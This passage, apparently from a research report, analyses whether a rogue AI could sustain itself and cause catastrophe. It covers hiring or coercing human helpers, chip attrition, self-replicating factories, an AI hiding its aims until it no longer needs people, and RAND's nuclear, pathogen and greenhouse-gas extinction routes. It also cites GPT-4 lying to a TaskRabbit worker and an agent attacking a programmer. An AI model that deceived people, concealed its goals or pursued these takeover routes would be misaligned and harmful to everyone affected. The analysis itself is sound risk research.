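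No treaty in force specifically bans or limits autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution supporting further talks, and three voted against. A separate group of government experts has a mandate to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, an autonomous weapon should also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask for further instructions. This requirement is directly relevant to unstoppable weapons, but a drone can meet it by running out of fuel, and the directive does not require a working link for recalling the weapon.

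### Persuading people

An AI agent could try to persuade people to do the jobs that robots can't yet do, such as fitting connectors and moving heavy equipment. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

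In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a chat on a neutral topic. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, for example, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

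| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Messages with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

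In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

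These results are of little help in judging whether an AI could talk somebody into sabotage, because giving 21 pence more to a famous charity carries no risk and everyone in the study had agreed to take part. The fading matters less than it first appears, because an escaped agent could talk to the same person every day. Participants in the policy experiments averaged about four conversations each, typically lasting about 14 minutes. Nobody has measured what months of daily contact would do.

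### Hiring people

Most people who run errands for strangers want the fee and don't need persuading. In a 2023 test by the group now called METR, GPT-4, with researchers' help, messaged a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to get past a check that blocks bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker did the job. In 2025 a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office at a loss, and employees of Andon Labs, the company that made Butter-Bench, restocked the shelves at its request.

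The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Far more people offered their services than found work, and a Wired reporter who tried it earned nothing. Agents may also pressure people instead of paying them. In the same month, one published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

An escaped population of agents could pay 1,750 full-time workers $40,000 a year each with half of the $140 million a year in the earlier email-fraud example. That is enough people to run a few warehouses or a small factory, but a national electricity company employs many times more.

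Human handlers have already directed serious crimes from a distance. In 2024 Dylan Earl, a British man in contact with Russia's Wagner group through the messaging app Telegram, organised an arson attack on a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. The men who set the fire did it for money. Police arrested Earl within weeks, and a court later sentenced him to 17 years in prison. An AI system could have written the handler's messages, and it would not have needed a body to do so. The case also shows how exposed such helpers are, since police can trace them through their faces, phones and bank accounts even if their employer has none of these.

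Other people help without knowing it. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries, and the drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. An AI agent could also divide a plan among people who don't know its purpose, with one renting a garage and another delivering a crate. This works best for a single surprise, because an attack gives people a reason to check what they are carrying, as it did for lorry drivers in Russia.

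### How long helpers would continue

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s offer some guidance on whether people would follow an AI system's orders when they can see the harm. Participants were told to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 continued to the maximum shock. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth did, and some lied about the shocks they were giving. An AI system that directs people through their phones would be giving orders remotely, like the absent experimenter. Later researchers found that many participants had doubted that the shocks were real, so even fewer people may obey when they are sure the harm is real.

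A larger group is also more likely to leak. If each helper had a 1% chance per week of working out the plan and going to the police, five helpers would have about a 61% chance of going undetected for ten weeks, and 50 helpers would have less than a 1% chance. The 1% is invented, and real rates can be far lower. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated in 2016 from exposed scandals that roughly four in a million insiders reveal a secret each year. But he deliberately used high estimates of how many people knew, which lowered the rate, and his insiders were mostly employees with careers to protect. Strangers hired through an app would have much less reason to be loyal to their employer.

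Force can keep people working. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be held in compounds and made to run online scams. Those compounds depend on walls and armed guards, and an AI agent would have to hire the guards too, who could leave.

People hired by an AI system would probably keep working for it longest if the work were lawful. People made leaded petrol and asbestos products for decades after doctors had warned about them, because the work was legal, the pay was regular and most of the damage appeared slowly in other people. An AI system that ran an ordinary-looking company could keep its staff in the same way. If it used them to black out their own cities, the staff would notice within hours, and their families would be among the victims.

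Some people might help an AI without pay. When OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users wanted a familiar chatbot back and had no reason to think it was hurting anyone.

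## Surviving without human maintenance

An AI system that relies on people could lose some of them if they quit, and it would lose all its human suppliers at once if it killed or defeated them. RAND's requirements for extinction include the ability to keep operating without humans, so the system would have to run power stations, replace broken parts and make new chips itself. AI Impacts, a project that researches the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too.

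*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gets a similar result from a mathematical model of two populations. In the model, if AI systems depend entirely on people to restore them after breakdowns, repeated shocks shrink the AI population relative to the human one. The AI population then does less harm to people, and the human population never falls to zero. The model describes gradual pressure on human growth, so it doesn't rule out a sudden attack that wipes out both populations.

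Dependence on human maintenance matters less for smaller disasters. A system that ruined one country's industry could still run on chips in another country, where people would keep maintaining them.

### What one data centre uses

In its estimate of the running costs of a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average and that cooling and electrical losses add 14%. On those figures the site draws about 810 megawatts, or 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what 650,000 American homes use. If all the equipment were the 14-kilowatt servers described earlier, the site would hold about 70,000 of them, with 570,000 chips.

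Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. If the pumps and fans stop, the servers overheat and shut down within minutes. Backup diesel generators usually have enough fuel for one to a few days. The grid needs gas, coal and staff, and operators have to keep supply equal to demand. A drop in demand upsets that balance too. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from the grid. Nobody has tested how long a grid would run without staff, and guesses range from days to months.

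A very small operation could last much longer than one with 70,000 servers. One server and its cooling need about 16 kilowatts around the clock, which 200 ordinary solar panels and a few electric-car batteries could supply in a sunny place. By the earlier assumptions, that server could run 50 agents. Somebody would have to wire up the equipment first, but then a rogue system might plausibly keep a few dozen agents running for years with little help.

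### How fast the chips would fail

Published failure rates for AI hardware vary widely, partly because they count different things. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days that Meta spent training a Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training run on 100,000 chips would hit a failure every 18 minutes. Not every interruption means a dead chip, since some faults disappear after a reboot. Training is also unusually fragile, because one bad chip can halt thousands of others. An escaped model that only had to run agents could use each server separately, so that one server's failure wouldn't stop the others.

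According to *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), the data scientist David Bader puts the rate of outright chip failure at about 9% a year. At that rate, the gigawatt data centre would lose about 140 chips a day. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses 30% a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose chips lasted 2.8 years on average. That is probably too pessimistic, since the replacements fitted in 2017 lasted longer. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, those failures could disable 22–46% of a fleet in a year.

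Other evidence suggests that AI chips last longer. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and that the head of AWS claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. He also found an online comment about a university cluster that had lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, or under 4% a year. Claims that AI chips last only about three years are mostly about how long they stay profitable. Fortune (2026) explains that newer chips do far more work per watt, so old ones become unprofitable long before they stop working. An AI that couldn't buy new chips would keep using the old ones.

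If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, (1 − f)^t of them are left after t years.

| Yearly failure rate | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% | 17 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | 1.9 years |

Without repairs, the number of usable servers would fall faster than the number of working chips. Suppose a large model needs at least six working chips in an eight-chip server, and chips fail independently at 9% a year. After five years, 62% of the chips would still work, but only 37% of the servers would have at least six working chips. A technician could recover much of the difference just by moving chips between servers.

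### Making a new chip

Repairs only slow the decline. To stop it, an AI would need new chips, and no single company makes those from start to finish.

| What a leading AI chip needs | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Pure silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan, and a few others |
| Light-sensitive coatings | A handful of firms, mostly Japanese |
| Machines that print the finest patterns | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf in Germany |
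| Machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US; Tokyo Electron in Japan |
| Manufacture of the processor | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the US |

The supply chain for advanced chips extends far beyond the firms nearest the finished product. One of ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines has more than 100,000 parts, and the company buys from about 5,000 suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. An AI could use older types of chip, which don't need ASML's most advanced machines, but it would use much more electricity for the same work and would still need printing machines, pure gases and clean rooms.

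An AI that controlled the semiconductor factories might still lack the knowledge to run them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, debate what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the equipment and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error.

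Much depends on how long the existing chips last. If rebuilding took 20 years and 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 15% of the original chips would still work at the end. The AI could still think, but it would think more slowly when it had the most problems to solve.

### Closure and machines that copy themselves

The chip is an extreme case of a general problem with closure, which is the share of a production system's parts, materials and energy that it can make without outside supply. A human body has low closure because it needs food, while the world economy, including its people, has nearly complete closure.

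In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began studying whether a machine could build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his design. A machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts with a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, throws it back if it isn't the one the tape specifies, and joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate. Then it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. Von Neumann later worked out a rigorous version on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states.

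His work shows that self-copying is logically possible. But his machine is given its parts, and how hard copying is depends heavily on what the surroundings supply. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Palisade's replication test was similar, because the agents copied weights onto computers that people had already built and plugged in.

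The 1980 NASA summer study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath tried to design a factory that could copy itself without a supply of ready-made parts. It sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon, with robots to mine the soil, a chemical plant to refine it, workshops to make and assemble parts, and a roof of solar cells. The factory would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy. If every copy did the same, there would be 512 factories in the tenth working year.

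The team divided closure into matter, energy and information, the last meaning the ability to direct every process. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90–96% closure was attainable in particular applications. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts" because a small but essential supply must come from outside. These include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, so an AI would be short of the electronics it runs on. Nobody has built a self-sufficient machine economy. The study concluded that complete closure was theoretically plausible, but that the smallest such economy "remains unknown".

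### A few missing parts

A simple equation shows what closure does to growth. Let N be the number of machines, r the rate at which each machine builds new ones, and d the rate at which machines fail:

dN/dt = (r − d)N

If each machine builds r new ones a year and a fraction d of machines fail each year, the population grows exponentially while r is larger than d, doubling every ln 2/(r − d) years. For example, if each machine builds 0.8 new ones a year and 10% fail, the population doubles in about a year.

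Suppose 1,000 such machines each weigh a tonne and can make all their own parts except four controller chips, which together weigh 40 grams. Their closure by mass is 99.996%. They have 8,000 chips in store, enough for 2,000 new machines. Allowing for failures, the population grows to 2,750 in about 17 months. Then the chips run out, r drops to zero, and the population halves about every seven years.

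Salvaging chips from failed machines can slow or stop the population's decline, but can't make it grow. If the machines recover every chip, they can replace each loss, so r equals d and the population stays at 2,750. If they recover half the chips, the population shrinks by about 5% a year. To grow again, they have to make new chips, which means building a chip factory and the equipment inside it.

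### The argument for an industrial explosion

If machines could make everything, industry might grow much faster than it does now. The research organisation Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. Its researchers argued in 2025 that AI systems would first direct human workers, and that robots and factories using existing physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Damon Binder, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. He then used a method of von Neumann's to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand. He found that it could double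 in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

The speed comes mostly from reinvestment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. If factories could also make robot workers, almost all output could go into expansion. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee would pay for itself in six weeks. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because today's industry makes few robots, and the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

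Estimates for robots alone vary more. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that yearly output was doubling every 10 months for four-legged robots and every eight years for robot arms. They also found a doubling time of six months for humanoids, but they distrust it because it starts from so few robots. They estimate from wartime production and similar cases that a surge in demand could cut the doubling time for established types to 10–16 months.

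They also found that the first part to run out would be the precision reducer, a compact gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers took the world's whole supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, but their estimate assumes an economy with ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers.

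### What could slow it down

The usual objection concerns mining, since a new mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to first production. Binder answers that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would barely slow growth. This doesn't address the delay, which matters because an economy that doubles every year needs twice as much ore next year. A machine economy might avoid the part of the delay caused by permits and negotiations, but it would still have to dig the pit and build the road.

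Construction and energy set similar limits. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. A data centre can be ready in a year, but 404 Media reports that the new energy infrastructure to power it could take a decade. Binder thinks cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several-fold, and that solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would then bring the doubling time closer to two years.

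Experiments can also be slow, and thinking faster would not make a wafer finish sooner. If an AI had to learn chip-making by running wafers through the full three-month process, it would get fewer than 30 consecutive attempts before a 9% annual failure rate halved its own fleet. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the AI could run many trials in parallel and test single steps in hours.

Tables of 402 industries also cannot show whether one particular mirror or bearing is available, and the controller chips show how much a single part can matter. Binder's answer to missing skills is that people could fill the gaps. If machines did 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they freed could do the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a good answer for a peaceful economy, but a system that had killed or alienated its workers couldn't use it, and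 would start with damaged industry instead of an investment boom. The industrial explosion argument therefore makes it more plausible that machines will one day maintain themselves, but gives little reason to think an AI could attack first and rebuild afterwards.

### Waiting until people are dispensable

An AI that depended on human maintenance could cooperate with people until machines had taken over the work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a self-preserving AI that still needed human labour could gain influence, pay people for tasks and pretend to share their goals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which AI systems governing the survivors of a war quietly build a robot economy before exterminating the survivors.

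AI Impacts objects that the AI would first have to test its skills, and that people would notice it running a chip factory or a power grid more easily than they would notice a hidden motive. This objection seems weak if companies automate their own factories and grids, because the owners would then pay for the tests as part of ordinary business. Binder expects competition to make such automation very hard to stop.

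The strategy needs a lasting aim, and the shutdown experiments provide little evidence for aims of that kind. The aim would have to survive retraining and the replacement of each model, without people discovering it in time. The longer the wait, the harder this would be. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand themselves without people within 10 years. Lee gives a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20. If people had a 10% chance each year of finding the aim or accidentally training it away (an invented figure), it would have a 35% chance of lasting 10 years and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50.

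The AI might not have to wait for complete self-sufficiency. Cotra suggests that a sizeable AI population might be sustained by millions of robots and a few thousand people wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered everywhere. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. On Lee's estimate, the AI would have to keep all those tens of millions alive and obedient.

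A patient AI would also do no visible damage while it waited, and in that time people could improve their defences or become more dependent on it. An AI without long-term aims has no reason to wait. It might destroy its own suppliers to finish a task, and its hardware would then run down without anybody switching it off, though possibly much too late for the people it had harmed.

### Biology and nanotechnology

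Living cells are the main reason to think that a system could make all its own parts without a world economy. A bacterium does this from simple chemicals, and some species can copy themselves in 20 minutes. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces small, self-replicating, partly biological machines, which might make AI self-sufficient before robots do. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades because it would need a different kind of technology.

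This reply assumes that an AI could design such machines with few enough experiments to finish before people noticed or its chips wore out. The AI would also need a laboratory and, at least at first, people or robots to do the bench work. And the designs would have to work outside the laboratory, where physical limits on growth apply (see the next section).

The new machines would then have to do the jobs that industry does now. A microbe that multiplies quickly could be a terrible weapon and still be unable to repair a pump or generate electricity for a server. To replace the chip industry, the machines would have to build processors, or an entirely different kind of computer that could run the AI. No known organism does either on command, so the proposal depends on inventions well beyond faster-growing cells.

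## How much damage to the climate, the biosphere and the population is possible

An AI system that kept itself running would still need a way to do harm on a very large scale, and extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe. Killing 99% of people would be the worst disaster in history, but about 82 million would survive, roughly the population of Germany. To cause extinction, an attacker would also have to kill the survivors, who would be the hardest people to reach.

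RAND's study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) is about this harder task. The team started from the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI could kill everybody, reasoning that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. One convincing scenario would refute it. For each of three possible means, the team asked what it would take to kill everybody and whether an AI could do that. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that they doubted the value to policymakers of forecasts, which often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%.

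The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's main findings.

| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | Too few warheads and too little smoke |
| Engineered pathogens | The team could not rule it out or say how likely it was | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Yes, though the AI's part in it is unclear | Making huge quantities unnoticed |

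This method can show that a route is physically possible, but it gives weaker evidence of safety, because three researchers may have missed a route. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND doesn't explain why a future AI would limit itself to these three routes. That is true, but anyone who thinks there is a fourth should describe it so others can check it.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer argues that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of them. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, so each warhead would have to contaminate about 4,000 square kilometres. An AI with control of launches couldn't use the whole stockpile quickly, because only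 about 3,900 warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases in January 2025, according to an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

The survivors would face famine. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and that more than five billion people could starve. Other researchers expect burning cities to produce much less soot, which would mean a smaller famine. Even on the higher estimate, more than a billion people would survive.

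RAND considers three ways in which AI could lead to nuclear use:

- A government could deliberately give AI a part in the decision to launch.
- An AI could deceive the people who make the decision, either with political messages or with false technical data.
- An AI could take control of nuclear systems without permission, if safeguards were weak.

Taking control of nuclear weapons is the route that films usually show, and the one outsiders know least about because governments keep the details secret. Publicly known safeguards include coded orders and rules requiring two officers to act together. An AI would have to defeat these safeguards or persuade people to bypass them, unless governments removed them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement set up no inspections.

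Deception has closer precedents in two false warnings of nuclear attack. In November 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training scenario into American warning computers, and screens showed a huge Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight as missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to be much larger. People caught both errors because the warnings didn't fit other evidence. A deliberate deceiver would try to make the evidence fit, and leaders would have only minutes to check it.

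An AI could also make nuclear war more likely without touching a launch system or deceiving anybody. RAND (2020) argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. If a country believes that its rival can find and destroy all its launchers, it has a reason to fire first. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND research, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that autonomous systems can make catastrophic war more likely without killing anyone. This seems more plausible than a stolen launch order, but it needs no rogue AI, and humans would still decide to fire missiles that nobody could recall after launch.

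### Engineered pathogens

Vermeer's team at RAND took pandemics more seriously as a means of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could revive the species. But the team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world.

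The main difficulty would come afterwards, because people would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find and kill each remaining group. If 1,000 isolated communities each had an independent 1% chance of surviving, the probability that all of them died would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. An AI that hunted the survivors would make their chances much less independent, but it would need people or capable robots to do the hunting.

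Past epidemics give limited guidance. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, but European societies survived. Disease can end a species: in 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked a fungal disease to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species. But many of those species lived in small areas, and amphibians, unlike people, can't use quarantine to slow a disease.

The Sociable also quotes RAND's warning that an attacker might combine methods. If an AI could fire nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered, the pathogen would not have to be as lethal. A small population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, even after the attack ended. For both reasons, examining each route separately is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. A combined attack would still require the AI to gain access to pathogens and nuclear weapons and keep operating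 while society collapsed.

### Potent greenhouse gases

Vermeer doesn't think an AI could cause human extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He writes that "a few hundred megatons" of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

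A simple formula gives a rough check:

warming = mass released × forcing per unit mass × warming per unit of forcing

Forcing is the extra heat that the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, is a good test case because it is the most potent greenhouse gas in common industrial use, weight for weight. A million tonnes of it, mixed through the whole atmosphere, adds a forcing of about 0.022 watts per square metre. By a central estimate of how strongly the climate responds, each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by about 0.77°C. On these figures, 300 million tonnes would eventually cause about 5°C of warming (300 × 0.022 × 0.77).

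The table assumes that somebody makes the gas over 20 years and compares yearly production with recent emissions of about 9,000 tonnes a year.

| Mass of gas | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming | Yearly production compared with recent emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tonnes | 2.2 | 1.7°C | 560 times |
| 300 million tonnes | 6.6 | 5°C | 1,700 times |
| 500 million tonnes | 11 | 8.5°C | 2,800 times |
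| 1 billion tonnes | 22 | 17°C | 5,600 times |

Five degrees is close to the temperature difference between the last ice age and the nineteenth century. Warming by that much would be a catastrophe, but people could probably still live near the poles. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that warming of 11–12°C would bring deadly combinations of heat and humidity to the places where most people live now, though not to colder regions. So Vermeer's conclusion is hard to reproduce with this formula unless "a few hundred" is close to a thousand, or the climate responds more strongly as it warms. Some models show such a response, and the formula is less reliable for such large changes.

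Researchers from Cambridge, Nanjing and other universities are less confident than Vermeer about ordinary climate change. In a paper covered by Fortune (2022), they called the worst cases "dangerously underexplored" and thought that societal collapse or even eventual extinction was possible. They were claiming that science can't yet rule out these outcomes, not predicting them. If they are right, an attacker would need less gas than the table suggests.

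Making 300 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride would take an enormous industry. The gas is 78% fluorine by weight, so that amount would contain as much fluorine as the world mines in roughly 50 years at the current rate. Vermeer's comparison with plastic makes the quantity sound more manageable than it is, because plastics come from one of the largest industries in the world. An AI would have to build an industry approaching that scale without anyone questioning its purpose.

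In RAND's scenario, as The Sociable describes it, an AI quietly stockpiles the gas and then releases it all at once. Air samples would not reveal a perfectly sealed stockpile, but if one-thousandth of a 300-million-tonne stockpile leaked, the amount of the gas in the atmosphere would roughly double. Scientists have detected much smaller releases. In 2018 they reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, were about 13,000 tonnes higher than a few years earlier. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

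After a release, the oceans would delay part of the warming for decades or longer. People could try to block some sunlight by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but they would have to keep replacing the particles for as long as the gas lasted. If they stopped, temperatures would rise quickly. Such a release is the clearest case in which switching off the AI would not undo the harm. RAND researchers call it a true extinction threat but admit it is unclear what AI would contribute. A human organisation with the same factories could do the same damage.

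### Damage from industrial growth

Industrial growth could do great environmental damage as a side effect, but RAND's team did not examine it. Damon Binder estimates that an economy run by AI and robots could double about once a year.

If energy use also doubled every year and the mix of fuels stayed the same, industry would emit about 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in five years. That is nearly as much as people have emitted since 1850, and it would add about 1°C of warming. By most estimates, one more year at that pace would exhaust the remaining fossil fuel reserves, so the machines would have to switch to other sources.

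Waste heat would remain a problem even with cleaner energy, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the sunlight arriving at Earth at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The planet reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Energy use would reach one percent of absorbed sunlight after about six doublings, when it would be about 60 times today's rate. The table uses the same climate response as the gas calculation.

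| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.03°C |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2°C |
| 6 | 1% | 1.9°C |
| 8 | 4% | 7.7°C |

The waste heat would hardly matter for most of this growth, but then two more doublings would turn a serious problem into a catastrophe. Today's AI uses far too little energy to have this effect. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which is about a quarter of one percent of the world's energy.

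Nuclear and fossil energy add heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight, but they need land. If panels produce an average of 40 watts per square metre, six doublings would take 32 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa. Even three doublings would take 4 million square kilometres, more than the area of India. A machine economy could therefore cause hunger by taking land from farmers or outbidding them for it. Panels in deserts or at sea would spare farmland but would still displace wildlife.

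Warming from waste heat is easier to reverse than warming from greenhouse gases because the heat stops when the machines stop. Dependence on the machines, or a system that blocked human intervention, could keep people from stopping the growth. Otherwise, they would have strong reasons to limit it long before the eighth doubling. If people had already lost control, machines that were indifferent to them could make much of the planet uninhabitable. This scenario is an exception to Vermeer's view that extinction requires a harmful objective, but it assumes far more industrial capacity than exists now.

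### Machines that consume living matter

Very small self-copying machines could damage the biosphere more directly, by using plants and animals as raw material. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of the idea of molecular manufacturing, warned in the 1980s of this danger, which became known as the "grey goo" problem. The most detailed calculation is in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), where "ecophagy" means eating the environment.

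Robert Freitas considered a hypothetical machine of about 70 million atoms that could copy itself in about 100 seconds, roughly ten times as fast as the fastest-reproducing bacteria. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and is about 23% carbon, which the machines could use to build copies. With no other limits, the descendants of one machine could use up all that carbon in about two hours.

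Several limits would slow self-copying machines. Wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from one place, though an attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places at once. Published designs also use some elements that are scarce in nature. A shortage of sulphur, for example, could make copying up to 41 times slower unless somebody changed the design.

Freitas thought that heat was the more restrictive limit. Building complex carbon structures gives off a lot of it, about 100 megajoules per kilogram by his estimate. The Earth has to radiate this heat into space along with the energy it receives from the Sun, and it radiates more as it warms. He calculated the shortest possible time for the machines' last doubling, when they would consume the second half of the biosphere:

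t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here t is the time in seconds, E is the heat released in joules, and T is the temperature of the Earth's surface in kelvin. The first term in the brackets is the power that the Earth radiates, and the second is the power of the sunlight. The result depends heavily on how hot the planet gets.

| Rise in the Earth's temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
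|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months |
| 19°C | 4 months |
| 39°C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days |

Machines that worked quickly would therefore reveal their presence. If they let the planet warm by as much as 19°C, heat would start to slow their growth when they made up only 0.001% of the mass of living things. Their last 17 doublings would then take about seven months.

Freitas's longest time seems too long. He assumes that the machines release about 5 × 10²³ joules, but he also calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³. If the machines had only that energy, they could finish in about four months with the same 4°C rise. He also says that much more efficient machines could finish the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without making water boil, but he knew of no design that could do this.

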